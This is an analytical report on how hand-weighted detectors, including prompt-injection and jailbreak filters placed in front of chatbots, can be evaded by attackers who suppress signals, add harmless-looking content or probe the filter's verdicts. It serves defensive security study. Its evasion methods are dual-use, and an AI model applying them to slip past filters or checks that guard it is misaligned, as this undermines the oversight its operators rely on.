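# How Hand-Weighted Heuristic Detectors Fail When Attackers Adapt to Them

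## How a hand-weighted detector works and who attacks it

A hand-weighted detector is a security filter that checks each input for several warning signs, adds points for each one it finds, and blocks the input if the total reaches a set threshold. People choose the points themselves instead of having a program fit them to data. Filters like this, or close to it, protect mailboxes, websites, company networks and, more recently, language models. They need little computing power and are easy to read. But they stay the same from day to day, while attackers can change what they send.

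### The score and the threshold

Each warning sign is a signal, and the number of points it adds when it fires is its weight. With n signals, the score of an input is

S = Σ wᵢxᵢ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where wᵢ is the weight of signal i, and xᵢ is 1 if that signal fires and 0 if it does not. The detector blocks the input when S ≥ τ. The number τ is the threshold.

Imagine a filter of this kind in front of a chatbot. It faces two sorts of attack, which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tell apart by whose wishes the attacker defies. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model produce something that its designer has ruled out. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read, such as a web page, so that the system acts against its user's intent. The invented filter has a threshold of 5 and four signals:

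| Signal | Weight |
|---|---|
| A: a known attack phrase | 4 |
| B: a request for a forbidden action | 3 |
| C: a long encoded string | 3 |
| D: odd punctuation | 2 |

A harmless message with odd punctuation triggers only D, scores 2 and passes. An attack that triggers all four signals scores 12, and the filter blocks it. No signal reaches 5 alone, so a student who quotes a known attack phrase to ask what it means scores 4 and gets an answer. Any two signals together do reach 5, so the filter makes the same decisions as one that gives every signal one point and blocks at 2. The differences between the weights 4, 3, 3 and 2 therefore have no effect at this threshold. An attacker only has to remove enough signals to score under 5, and some signals are harder to give up than others.

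Real scorers are more elaborate. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) published every weight of a scorer they wrote for language-model prompts. An attempt to override earlier instructions adds 3.6 points, a sign of encoding or filter evasion adds 2.8, an instruction to take on a new role adds 1.2, and a term from a harmful subject area adds 0.9. Some pairs add extra points. A prompt with both an override and evasion gets another 2.0, for a total of 8.4. (The formula still holds, because a pair can count as a separate signal that fires only when both halves are present.) Other rules subtract points when a prompt seems to discuss attacks for study or defense, unless stronger evidence is present.

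One of Akinrele and Gowda's benchmark prompts was an explicit request for help exploiting a software flaw and hiding the evidence. Its score of 0.9 came only from the harmful-subject signal. The wording matched none of the evasion patterns, so a higher weight on evasion would not have changed the score. Akinrele and Gowda fed the score to trained models instead of using it alone as a gate, and kept the list of fired rules as an audit trail.

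A detector can add up rule scores without being hand-weighted. SpamAssassin, an open-source mail filter, adds the scores of the rules that a message matches and compares the total with a threshold. But Apache SpamAssassin's *SpamAssassin score file* attributes its main block of default scores to a perceptron, a simple learning algorithm that searched for the best values using mail already sorted into spam and non-spam.

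### Detection and false alarms

The detection rate is the share of attacks that the filter flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, and lowering it raises both. Suppose a programmer pastes an encoded string with odd punctuation into the chatbot. Signals C and D fire, the score is 5, and the filter blocks a harmless question. Raising the threshold to 6 lets the question through, along with every attack that fires only C and D, or only B and D. Lowering it to 4 catches attacks that fire only A, but also flags the student who quoted the phrase. A plot of the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold is called the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. Changing the threshold only moves the filter along this curve, so the designer needs better signals or better weights to raise the curve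 itself.

The right threshold depends on who bears the errors. Apache SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores* describes the default threshold of 5.0 as "quite aggressive", suitable for a single user, and advises internet providers to use 8.0 or 10.0. A higher threshold flags less legitimate mail as spam, which matters more to a provider responsible for its customers' mail than to a user who can check their own spam folder.

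Lowering the false alarm rate can sharply reduce the share of attacks a detector catches. Akinrele and Gowda fitted a linear model to word frequencies, hand-made flags for attack phrases and the components of their hand-weighted score. On harmful and harmless requests from collections it had not trained on, the model detected 9% of attacks at a 1% false alarm rate, 29% at 5% and 42% at 10%. They also tested how well models could tell injection attacks from harmless prompts that deliberately contain attack-like words. A model using word frequencies alone detected 54% of these attacks at a 5% false alarm rate. Adding the hand-made flags cut detection to 5% at the same false alarm rate, presumably because the flags also fired on the harmless prompts.

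Low false alarm rates matter because attacks are usually rare. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) tested a rule engine with 93 hand-written patterns on 5,000 texts of the kind that pass between language models and outside tools. It caught 61% of the attacks and flagged 6% of the harmless texts. If ten out of 10,000 requests were attacks, the engine would catch about six of them and raise about 600 false alarms. A second rule module in the same system caught 84% of the attacks but flagged 53% of the harmless texts, far too many for a rule that blocks requests. Both results may overstate the system's accuracy, since its developers built and tuned it on the same collection.

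The error rates also depend on what counts as a flag. The second module feeds a larger pipeline that can allow a request, refer it to a person or deny it, and that can run with or without a language model to review doubtful cases. Without the language model, the pipeline has a false alarm rate of 11.7% and a detection rate of 95% if a referral counts as a flag. If only a denial counts, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş calculate a false alarm rate of 1.5%, but the detection rate drops below 1%. This version of the pipeline sent more than two thirds of all traffic to a person.

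### Why people still choose weights by hand

The simplest reason to set weights by hand is that fitting them requires labelled attacks, and a team that has just launched a service may have almost none. *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (2025) lists scarce attack data and security staff's lack of machine-learning skills among the obstacles to machine learning in companies. It cites a study in which only 10% of the participating security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for intrusions, used monitoring tools based on AI or machine learning.

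Those teams also want to know why an alert fired, and to change the rule if it was wrong. A hand-weighted score answers the first need with a list of fired signals and their points. It meets the second with an edit to one number, with no retraining. *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (2026) gives much the same account of why operations centres remain heavily dependent on rules: they need detections that they can interpret and tune to local conditions. (This evidence covers detection rules in general, weighted or not.)

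One drawback of easy editing is that the exceptions people add to silence false alarms accumulate in rule collections and stay there, as *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports. Because attention is the scarcest resource in these teams, analysts tend to silence a noisy rule and have little incentive to check later whether the exception is still needed. Each exception also creates a set of inputs on which the signal no longer fires.

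### When crude weights are good enough

Weights that nobody fitted have respectable statistical support. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes called a weighted sum "improper" if its weights come from intuition, chance or treating every variable alike, rather than from a method that finds the best fit. He compared such sums with expert judgment and with fitted weights.

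In one study, human judges predicted the first-year grades of 90 graduate students from ten measures, including test scores and peer ratings. Their predictions had an average correlation of .33 with the actual grades. Weights fitted by regression reached .57 on fresh cases, and equal weights reached .60. Even random weights with the right signs averaged .51. Equal weights beat fitted ones in three of the four studies where Dawes could compare them on fresh cases. The exception was a psychiatric diagnosis task with 861 patients and 11 test scores, where fitted weights reached .46 and equal weights reached .34.

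Sample size partly explains this, because fitted weights are unstable when cases are few. Dawes put the number needed to do better than equal weights as high as 15 or 20 cases per variable. As a rough guide for detectors, that would mean 60 to 80 labelled cases for the invented filter and about 1,400 to 1,900 for an engine with 93 patterns. The other reason is that sums of the same variables with different weights tend to be highly correlated. If X and Y are uncorrelated and on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of .80. People are good at choosing the variables and judging whether each one should raise or lower the score, but bad at combining them in their heads.

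So a designer who picks sensible signals and guesses the weights may lose little accuracy, as long as the inputs keep coming from the same source. That condition held for Dawes because the students' test scores were already on file, and no student could alter them after seeing the formula. His result is also about how well a sum ranks a whole population. Two sets of weights can agree on nearly all of that population while both fail on a few odd cases, and an attacker looks for those cases.

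*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) points out that nearly all methods of learning from data assume that the process producing the data does not depend on the classifier. Spammers broke this assumption by inserting innocent words into their messages and splitting up suspicious ones, and when filters caught on to those tricks, the spammers found others. Unlike ordinary drift, in which data change over time for unrelated reasons, these changes are a response to the filter. Fitting the weights to past mail does not solve the problem, because spammers sent that mail before they encountered the new weights.

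The problem also arises outside crime. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) studies decision rules that people can profit from gaming, and develops a method that accounts for how hard each behavior is to fake. In a large field experiment in Kenya, rules made this way outperformed rules fitted by standard methods.

### Who attacks, and what they know

A static attack is made without regard to the detector it will meet, like an old jailbreak copied from a forum and sent to every chatbot in reach. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against a particular detector. How much a test result means depends on which kind of attack the test used. Nasr and colleagues complain that most defenses for language models have been tested only against fixed lists of known attack prompts, or general-purpose attack programs that nobody adjusted to the defense. Akinrele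 and Gowda, like Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, measured detection on fixed collections, so their rates describe static attacks only.

Attackers also differ in what they can see. With white-box access to a weighted-sum detector, they know its signals, weights and threshold. With black-box access, they can only submit inputs and observe the answers. Nasr and colleagues divide black-box access further, by whether the answer includes the score or only the decision. If it includes the score, an attacker can delete one suspicious feature and see how many points it was worth. If the answer is only "blocked" or "passed", the attacker can't see a drop from 12 to 8 unless it crosses the threshold. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses the term gray-box access for anything between full knowledge and none. Someone who knows which phrases a filter matches, but not how many points each one carries, would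 have gray-box access.

NIST classes adaptive attacks as white-box attacks because the attacker knows which protections are in place. This report treats the attacker's access and whether they adapt as separate questions, because someone with only black-box access can still adapt by sending variants and keeping the ones that pass, while someone who has the source code may not bother to read it.

NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical kind and white-box analysis as a way to test against the worst case. Nasr and colleagues judge a defense as if the attacker knew its design, following a rule of cryptography that dates back to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. For hand-weighted detectors, that assumption is often accurate. Anyone can download SpamAssassin's rules and scores, and a company that adopts a published scorer without changing the weights gives attackers white-box access from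 the first day.

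## The cheapest way under a known threshold

An attacker with white-box access to a detector can plan an evasion before sending anything, but the plan has to account for what the attacker loses with each change. A spammer who drops the word "free" has a weaker advertisement, and malware that no longer steals passwords is useless to its author. The evasion cost is the least an attacker must spend or give up to bring a working attack below the threshold.

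Suppose that suppressing signal i costs cᵢ, counted in effort or in lost usefulness. To bring an input with score S below the threshold τ, the attacker has to remove more than S − τ points. If R is the set of signals they suppress, their problem is:

minimise Σ cᵢ over R, subject to Σ wᵢ over R > S − τ

Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, use a linear cost function of this kind, with a separate price for changing each feature. For the invented chatbot filter, the costs might look like this:

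| Signal | Weight | Cost to suppress | Points removed per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a known attack phrase | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| B: a request for a forbidden action | 3 | 6 | 0.5 |
| C: a long encoded string | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| D: odd punctuation | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Tidying punctuation takes almost no effort and rewording a phrase takes a little, but an attacker who gives up B loses most of what they wanted.

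The attack that fires all four signals scores 12, so the attacker has to remove at least 8 points to get under 5. Any two signals together reach the threshold, so only one can stay. Keeping B is cheapest, because suppressing A, C and D removes 9 points and costs 4. Keeping A would cost 8, and keeping C or D would cost 9. With only B firing, the attack scores 3 and the forbidden request gets through unchanged.

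### A knapsack problem

When the attacker chooses which signals to suppress, they also choose which to keep. The kept signals' points must total less than τ, and their total suppression cost should be as high as possible. This is the knapsack problem, named after a hiker who fills a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable items. Here a signal's points are the item's weight, its suppression cost is the item's value, and the threshold sets the bag's capacity.

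A detector gets very little protection from the fact that the knapsack problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. Four signals allow only 16 combinations, and 20 signals allow about a million, which a computer can check in seconds. For longer lists, Dalvi and colleagues round the weights to whole numbers and use dynamic programming, which finds the cheapest way to remove one point, then two, and so on, reusing earlier answers.

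Often the attacker doesn't need a program. They can rank the signals by wᵢ/cᵢ, the points removed per unit of cost, and suppress them from the top until the score is low enough. In the invented filter, they would suppress C first, then A and D, which is the cheapest combination. The ranking can miss a cheaper combination in other cases, because real signals are all or nothing and the last one suppressed may remove more points than necessary. It would always be right if attackers could suppress part of a signal.

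The ratios also give a lower bound on the evasion cost. If no signal yields more than r points per unit of cost, evasion must cost more than (S − τ)/r. For the invented filter, r is 3 and the bound is 7/3, or about 2.3, well below the true cost of 4. Dalvi and colleagues use the same inequality to find messages that a spammer would leave alone because disguising them would cost more than it earned.

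### Moving weight to what the attacker needs

A designer who knows the cost of suppressing each signal can move points from low-cost signals to high-cost ones. If A has a weight of 1, B 6, C 3 and D 2, the full attack still scores 12. But B now reaches the threshold alone, so the attacker has to suppress it, at a cost of 6. The remaining signals score 6, and suppressing either C or D brings the score below 5. Suppressing A instead would leave exactly 5, which the filter blocks. The evasion cost rises from 4 to 7.

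An attacker who follows the ranking here suppresses C, D and then B, for a cost of 8. This is more than necessary, because either C or D can stay. An attacker who notices this afterwards can reduce the cost to 7.

This protection causes more false alarms. A harmless message that triggered only B used to score 3 and pass, but now the filter blocks it. A novelist who asks how a burglar would get past an alarm may not get an answer. If one harmless request in a hundred resembles B, the filter wrongly blocks at least 100 of every 10,000 harmless requests. Some attacks also become easier. A known attack phrase with a long encoded string used to score 7, but now it scores 4 and passes.

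*Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017) describes a similar trade-off for detectors that learn from data. Drawing the boundary more tightly around legitimate samples forces attackers to imitate them more closely. That may be impossible for some attacks. A malicious PDF, for example, must still contain a working exploit. But the tighter boundary probably also raises the false alarm rate.

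This assumes that an attacker can avoid triggering B only by dropping the request. If B only matches a list of forbidden phrases, a paraphrase might avoid them at a cost of 1. The evasion cost would then be 2 under the new weights, compared with 3 under the old ones, so extra weight on a signal that is easy to avoid makes the filter weaker.

### The largest weight and the case for even weights

Designers who can't estimate costs can still count signals. Let w_max be the largest weight among the signals that fire. Suppressing k signals removes at most k × w_max points, and the attacker has to remove more than S − τ, so

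k > (S − τ)/w_max

With the original weights this gives 7/4, so the attacker must suppress at least two signals. They actually need to suppress three, because the bound ignores that the other weights are smaller. If all four signals had a weight of 3, the bound would be 7/3, so the attacker would have to suppress at least three. For a given total score, the largest weight is smallest when all the weights are equal, so equal weights give the strongest guarantee.

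Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, proposed evening out the weights in spam filters as a defense. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010) explained Kolcz and Teo's reasoning in *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*. A learning algorithm gives the largest weights to the words that best separate spam from legitimate mail in its training data. Spammers can guess many of those words, and changing a few may be enough to get past the filter. If the designer limits the largest weights and raises the smaller ones, spammers have to change more words. But the filter may lose accuracy on ordinary mail because it relies less on the most informative words.

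One of Kolcz and Teo's methods trains several classifiers, each on a random selection of the signals, and averages their weights. When a selection leaves out the strongest signals, the weaker ones get more weight.

Biggio and colleagues tested the idea on SpamAssassin, whose developers adjust the perceptron's scores by hand to make the filter harder to evade. The researchers measured how evenly the weight was spread, on a scale from 0, where one signal has all the weight, to 1, where all weights are equal. The developers' scores reached 0.601, while two sets of weights learned by standard algorithms reached 0.2 and 0.147. On unaltered mail, the developers' scores were slightly less accurate. Their area under the ROC curve for false alarm rates up to 10% was 0.0974, compared with about 0.098 for the learned weights, out of a possible 0.1.

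In this test, the hand-adjusted scores, with their even weights, held up much better than the learned ones against an attacker who knew every weight and changed the heaviest signals first. They did no better against an attacker with a partly wrong idea of the weights, and they did worse against one who chose signals at random.

In the same authors' tests of filters that score individual words, attackers who knew the weights had to change far fewer words. To cut one filter's ROC area from 0.0994 to 0.08, an attacker who knew the weights had to change fewer than 20 words per message. An attacker with a partly wrong ranking of the words had to change more than 60, and one who chose words at random had to change more than 400.

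### When even weights do not help

Kolcz and Teo count the signals an attacker changes, which is a fair measure of effort only if every signal takes about the same effort to change. In the invented filter, some signals take more effort than others. Giving all four signals a weight of 3 leaves the effort needed for evasion unchanged at 4. The uneven weights of 1, 6, 3 and 2 raise it to 7, even though they let the attacker suppress only two signals instead of three.

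The earlier floor on the evasion cost, (S − τ)/r, is highest when every signal yields the same number of points per unit of cost, that is, when the weights are proportional to the costs. Even weights are the special case where all the costs are equal. For the invented filter, proportional weights guarantee a cost above 5.8, and the actual cost is 6. The weights of 1, 6, 3 and 2 happen to do better against this particular attack, but their guaranteed minimum is much lower.

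Other researchers have also found limits to evenness. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) compares evenness with a direct measure of how many features an attacker must change, and suggests that it may be a poor substitute. Evenness depends only on the weights, not on the data. For example, a heavily weighted signal that attacks never trigger makes the weights less even but gives an attacker nothing to remove.

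*On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017) finds that the best weights depend on how attackers change features. Classifiers with capped, fairly even weights held up best when attackers changed a few features a lot, as they do with spam and malicious PDF files. Attacks on detectors that use on-or-off signals also fit this case. Ordinary learned weights did better when attackers changed many features slightly, as they might with the pixels of an image.

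Globerson and Roweis argued in 2006 that spreading weight evenly is too generic a remedy. Their method trains the classifier against the most damaging deletion of features an attacker could make in the specific task.

### Adding harmless content

Some detectors subtract points for signs that an input is harmless, and an attacker can add those signs. Suppose the designer adds a signal E to offset the new false alarms from B. E subtracts 4 points when a message looks like a security lesson, and imitating a lesson adds 1 to the evasion cost. The attacker can now keep B, suppress C and D, and trigger E. This gives a score of 1 + 6 − 4 = 3 and lowers the evasion cost from 7 to 3.

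In the knapsack problem, triggering a negative signal is another way to lower the score, and often the easiest, because adding text leaves the original attack intact. Capping all subtractions at one point would bring the cost back to 7, since B would again reach the threshold alone. Akinrele and Gowda's scorer instead subtracts nothing when it finds stronger evidence of an attack.

Dalvi and colleagues showed how much damage added words can do by modelling spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter was naive Bayes, a weighted sum whose weights come from word counts. Words that are more common in spam raise a message's score, and words that are more common in legitimate mail lower it. The spammer gains 20 points for each spam message that gets through and loses 1 for each word changed. The filter gains from correct decisions and loses from errors, and it loses at least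 ten times as much from blocking a legitimate message as from missing spam.

In the game, the spammer moves first and has full knowledge of the filter. For each message, the spammer finds the cheapest changes that would get it through, but sends it unchanged if making them would cost more than it would earn. In one version, the spammer could only add words. Every word cost the same, so the best plan was to start with the most innocent-looking ones. The test mail came from a linguistics mailing list and included 481 spam messages. The filter missed 94 of them before the attack and all 481 after it. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the filter missed 408.

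For each incoming message, the revised filter works out which original spam messages the spammer would have turned into this one, and counts their probability as evidence of spam. It missed only 93 spam messages when the spammer added words and 164 when the spammer used synonyms, and it blocked no more than one legitimate message out of 2,412.

These results depend on each side knowing the other's costs and on the spammer not expecting the filter to respond. Lowd and Meek call the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic, and Biggio and colleagues make a similar criticism of the whole model. A spammer who added a few more words than necessary would no longer match the predicted disguise and would probably get more messages through.

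Dalvi and colleagues also let the filter and the spammer keep adapting to each other. When the spammer's method was to add words, the two never reached a stable state. The filter began to treat the added words as signs of spam, so the spammer stopped using them. The filter then treated them as innocent again, and the spammer went back to them. The filter's performance alternated between two levels.

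### Edits that change several signals

A single edit can remove several signals at once, which the calculation so far has not taken into account. If one rewording removes both A and D with 2 units of effort, evasion under the original weights takes 3 units instead of 4. The attacker is then choosing between edits, so w_max in the bound must be the most points that any one edit can remove. Extra points for pairs of signals raise that number. In Akinrele and Gowda's scorer, removing the override from a prompt that also shows evasion takes away 5.6 of its 8.4 points.

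Attackers can also replace one feature with another that serves the same purpose, as spammers do with synonyms. Li and Vorobeychik show in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* that this causes severe problems for detectors that use only a reduced set of features. The shorter the list of words a filter checks, the easier it is to find a substitute that is not on it.

Some edits suppress one signal but set off another. Suppose the only way to hide the attack phrase in A is to encode it, which fires C. The attacker can no longer suppress both A and C, so the easiest remaining option is to keep A and suppress B, C and D. The evasion cost under the original weights is then 8, which is twice what it was before and higher than under the reweighted filter. Designers can try to raise the evasion cost this way by adding signals that detect the usual ways of hiding other signals.

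Floris, Scano and colleagues (2023), in *ModSec-AdvLearn*, observed both effects in a web firewall with 62 rules against SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a website's input. They used an automated tool to rewrite attacks until the firewall was less likely to flag them. More than a third of the rules fired less often on the rewritten attacks, while some others fired only on those attacks, as a side effect of the rewriting. Training on rewritten attacks shifted weight towards the rules that the tool had failed to suppress or had triggered by accident. But it also gave negative weights to some of the rules that the tool could suppress, which made new evasions possible.

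### Signals on paper and working attacks

Biggio and colleagues simulated their attacks by switching signals on or off in each message's list, without rewriting any email. This is quick, but it assumes that every list of signals could be produced by a message that still serves the spammer's purpose. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes such feature-space attacks from problem-space attacks, which change the actual email, program or file.

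An attacker who has found the ideal list of signals still has to build a program that matches it, and usually can't derive one directly from the list. Pierazzi and colleagues name four conditions for a real attack. The attacker must be able to make the changes, and the altered program must still do its job, look ordinary to a person who inspects it, and survive any cleaning the defender does first, such as removing unused code. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) concludes that these difficulties make malware detectors much harder to attack than systems in many other fields.

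A test on paper can therefore make a detector look weaker or stronger than it is. Drebin, an Android malware detector, adds up learned weights for features such as the permissions an app requests and the suspicious functions it calls. In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) designed a version with more even weights, so that an attacker would have to change more features. This version detected slightly less malware when nobody was trying to evade it.

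Pierazzi and colleagues evaded both versions with a program that transplants pieces of other software into a malicious app. They used a collection of 170,000 apps, and the program took a few minutes on average to produce an evasive one. Earlier studies had represented the attacker's budget as a limit on the number of changed features, but that limit mattered less for these attacks. One transplant can change many features at once, so changing more features need not take the attacker much more effort.

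Side effects may not hinder attackers much either. *PAD* (2023) reports that they did not notably weaken attacks in preliminary experiments with a refined set of Drebin's features. A designer who counts on encoded text to give away a hidden phrase, as in the invented filter, would have to confirm with working attacks that the phrase can't be hidden another way.

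## Learning the rule by probing it

An attacker who doesn't know a detector's weights can send it test inputs, or probes, and observe its outputs. How many probes the attacker needs depends mainly on how much information each output contains.

### Scores, rule names and verdicts

If the detector returns its score, the attacker only has to solve a set of equations to find the weights. A weighted sum of n signals has n unknown weights, so n well-chosen probes are enough. With the invented chatbot filter, four messages that each fire one signal would return 4, 3, 3 and 2. A few more probes would show the lowest score that the filter blocks. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) describes attacks of this kind on online services that return a confidence value with each prediction. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of d features into a probability, and according to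 *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020), d + 1 random inputs will very probably reveal all d weights and the constant added to the sum.

Defenders can make this harder by rounding the scores or adding noise to them (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026, *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*). They can also stop returning scores.

An attacker who can see which rules fired, but not their points, can still tell whether a rewording has removed a signal. With the verdicts as well, the attacker could work out that the invented filter passes any one signal alone and blocks any two, which is all the attacker needs to know. Akinrele and Gowda keep lists of fired rules as an audit trail, and these would help any attacker who could read them. In a system with several layers, the name of the layer that blocked a message would also help.

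If the detector returns only "blocked" or "passed", each probe gives the attacker at most one bit of information. Many probes give less, because the attacker could have guessed the result.

### Reverse engineering from verdicts alone

In 2005, Lowd and Meek asked how much an attacker could achieve by seeing only whether a filter blocks or passes each message. They assumed that the attacker knows which features the filter uses, can submit messages with any combination of them, and starts with one message that is blocked and one that passes. The attacker also has an ideal message and a measure of how undesirable each change to it would be.

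Lowd and Meek call a type of filter "ACRE learnable" (for adversarial classifier reverse engineering) if some method always finds the lowest-cost passing message with a reasonable number of probes. That number can grow no faster than a polynomial in the number of features and the length of the descriptions of the filter and the two examples. Doubling the number of features might multiply the probes by four or eight, but it would not square them. A type of filter is ACRE k-learnable if the method only guarantees a passing message with at most k times the lowest cost. Neither definition requires the attacker to recover the whole rule.

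Some features can take any value, such as the share of capital letters in a message. For weighted sums of such features, the method works as follows:

1. Change the blocked example one feature at a time until it matches the passing one. The verdict must flip at some point, and the feature that flipped it must carry weight. This takes at most n probes.
2. Adjust that feature by repeated halving until the message is almost exactly at the threshold, then move it one unit back to the passing side. The score is now a known distance below the threshold.
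3. Change each of the other features alone until the verdict flips. A feature that has to move half a unit has twice the weight of the first one, and a feature that has to move four units has a quarter of it.
4. Find the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, and change only that one in the ideal message until it passes.

The last step is to rank the features by wᵢ/cᵢ, as before, which is always right for features like these. The attacker can get as close to the minimum cost as they like. Extra precision takes few additional steps, because ten more halvings narrow a range about a thousandfold.

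On-or-off signals are harder to probe, because the attacker can't move them gradually towards the threshold. Lowd and Meek proved that even finding out whether a signal can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, like the knapsack problem. But they also found a method that works when every change is equally undesirable to the attacker. The attacker takes a message that passes and lists how it differs from the ideal message. They then try undoing one difference, or replacing two with a single new one, and keep any result that still passes.

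When no such step works, the message has at most twice the minimum number of changes. If a passing message with fewer than half as many changes existed, one of its changes would lower the score by more than two of the attacker's changes combined, so the attacker could still swap those two for that one. Trying every possible swap takes about n³ probes per round. Lowd and Meek reduced this number by testing about n pairs of changes instead of all n².

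Suppose an attacker uses this method on the invented filter, starting from a message with none of the four signals. Restoring A gives a score of 4, which passes. Restoring any other signal as well gets the message blocked, and no swap helps. The attacker has suppressed B, C and D, and three changes is the minimum. But at the costs given earlier, these changes cost 8, while keeping B instead of A would cost only 4. The guarantee does not cover unequal costs, although an attacker who knows which signal they most want to keep can try restoring it first.

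Lowd and Meek tested the method on two spam filters trained on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages. One was naive Bayes, and the other was a maximum entropy model, which learns the weights of its sum in a different way. The attacker could add or remove words from one of three lists. Lowd and Meek ran 1,000 searches for each combination of filter and list:

| Filter | Words the attacker could use | Median words changed | Median probes | Most probes |
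|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 from a dictionary | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 random | 31 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 from a dictionary | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 random | 12 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

More than half of the searches ended within 17% of the lowest possible cost, and the worst was 50% above it. These figures exclude the 16% of naive Bayes runs and 28% of maximum entropy runs in which the attacker never found a first word that changed the verdict. The maximum entropy filter was easier to evade because it had more large weights, which is consistent with the earlier argument for even weights.

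A hand-weighted detector with a few dozen signals should take far fewer probes to learn than a filter with thousands of words, provided the attacker can guess the signals. Lowd and Meek designed their method to be easy to analyse, and expected that an attacker who knew the field could use many fewer probes.

### Evasion without recovering the rule

Getting past a detector can be much easier than recovering its rule. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) studies detectors for which either the blocked inputs or the passing ones form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two members stays inside the set. Weighted sums are the simplest case, and another is an anomaly detector that passes everything within a certain distance of normal traffic. Mapping the whole boundary of a convex set can take a number of probes that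 grows exponentially with the number of features, but the attacker only needs one input that passes and stays close to the intended attack.

Suppose the blocked set is convex and the costs of separate changes add up. Each probe changes one feature of the ideal attack, up or down, by an amount that costs C. With D features, this takes up to 2D probes. If the detector blocks them all, convexity guarantees that it also blocks every combination of changes that costs C or less. If one probe passes, evasion costs at most C. The attacker then picks a new C between the known limits on the minimum cost and repeats the test. With 100 features and a minimum cost between 1 and 1,024, seven rounds and at most 1,400 probes would bring the attacker within 10% of the minimum.

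Nelson and colleagues also give a refined version that needs on the order of L + D√L probes, where L is the number of rounds. For weighted sums, this is fewer than Lowd and Meek's method needs. No method can guarantee success with fewer probes than the larger of L and D.

The result depends on how the attacker measures the size of a change. With straight-line distance, the number of probes again grows exponentially if only the blocked set is convex. This doesn't protect a weighted sum, because its blocked and allowed sets are both convex.

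The theory assumes that features vary continuously and that the detector stays fixed and always gives the same answer to the same input, so it excludes randomised detectors. Nelson and colleagues note that real attackers may get noisy answers or know only some of the features, and that they have to send an actual email, not a list of feature values. For these reasons, the researchers see their algorithms mainly as a way for analysts to find weaknesses in their own filters.

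### Practising on a substitute

Attackers can also do most of the search where the defender can't see it. They build a substitute detector, tune an attack against it, and send only the finished attack to the real one. This is called a transfer attack, and it can work because models trained for the same task often make the same mistakes.

In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) tested whether pictures altered slightly to fool one image classifier would also fool a second, trained on the same collection of small pictures. Depending on the method, 59% or 74% did. When the attacker wanted a particular wrong label, 19% did. Training the second classifier on similar altered pictures beforehand reduced these rates to 16%, 14% and 1% respectively, but its error rate on ordinary pictures rose from 7.8% to 14.6%.

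The attacker in this test had the target's own training data. Lee and colleagues see the need for closely matching data as a drawback of transfer attacks, along with the computation it takes to imitate a complicated model.

Attackers don't need a substitute for a detector whose rules are open source. They can install SpamAssassin, for example, and test any number of messages on their own computers. The target may use different settings, but a message tuned to score just under the default threshold will also pass at an internet provider that uses a higher one. Private rules or a lower threshold might still catch it.

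### What secrecy is worth

Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about how it works except the key. Ciphers can meet this standard because there are too many possible keys to try, and a user can replace a key that leaks. A detector's weights make a poor key because probes gradually expose them, and replacing them changes which harmless inputs the detector blocks.

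Defenders can reply that secrecy still delays attackers. Even against the easiest of Lowd and Meek's targets, the median search took about 9,000 probes, while an attacker who knew the weights would have needed none. Each probe gave the operator a chance to notice, so the length of the delay depends on whether the operator can recognise probing and stop it.

### Banning accounts that probe

An attacker searching for a way past a detector tends to submit long runs of similar inputs. A stateful defense stores past inputs and compares each new one with them. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the defense rejects the input or bans the account (*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, 2023). Researchers have also proposed such defenses against attackers who try to copy a model.

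Chen and colleagues built an early version for image classifiers. It converts each picture into a short list of numbers, and pictures that look alike get similar lists. It then measures the average distance from each new picture to the 50 most similar pictures from the same account. If that average falls below a limit, the defense cancels the account. They set the limit so that only 0.1% of ordinary training pictures would trigger it.

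Two standard attacks still succeeded every time, but one triggered an average of 288 detections per altered picture and the other 6,377, so an attacker would have needed about that many accounts. Chen and colleagues then disguised the probes by altering each so that it no longer resembled the others but would probably get the same answer. The best version succeeded 76% of the time and triggered 97 detections. They estimated that avoiding detection altogether would raise the price of one successful picture from about $20 to $1,500.

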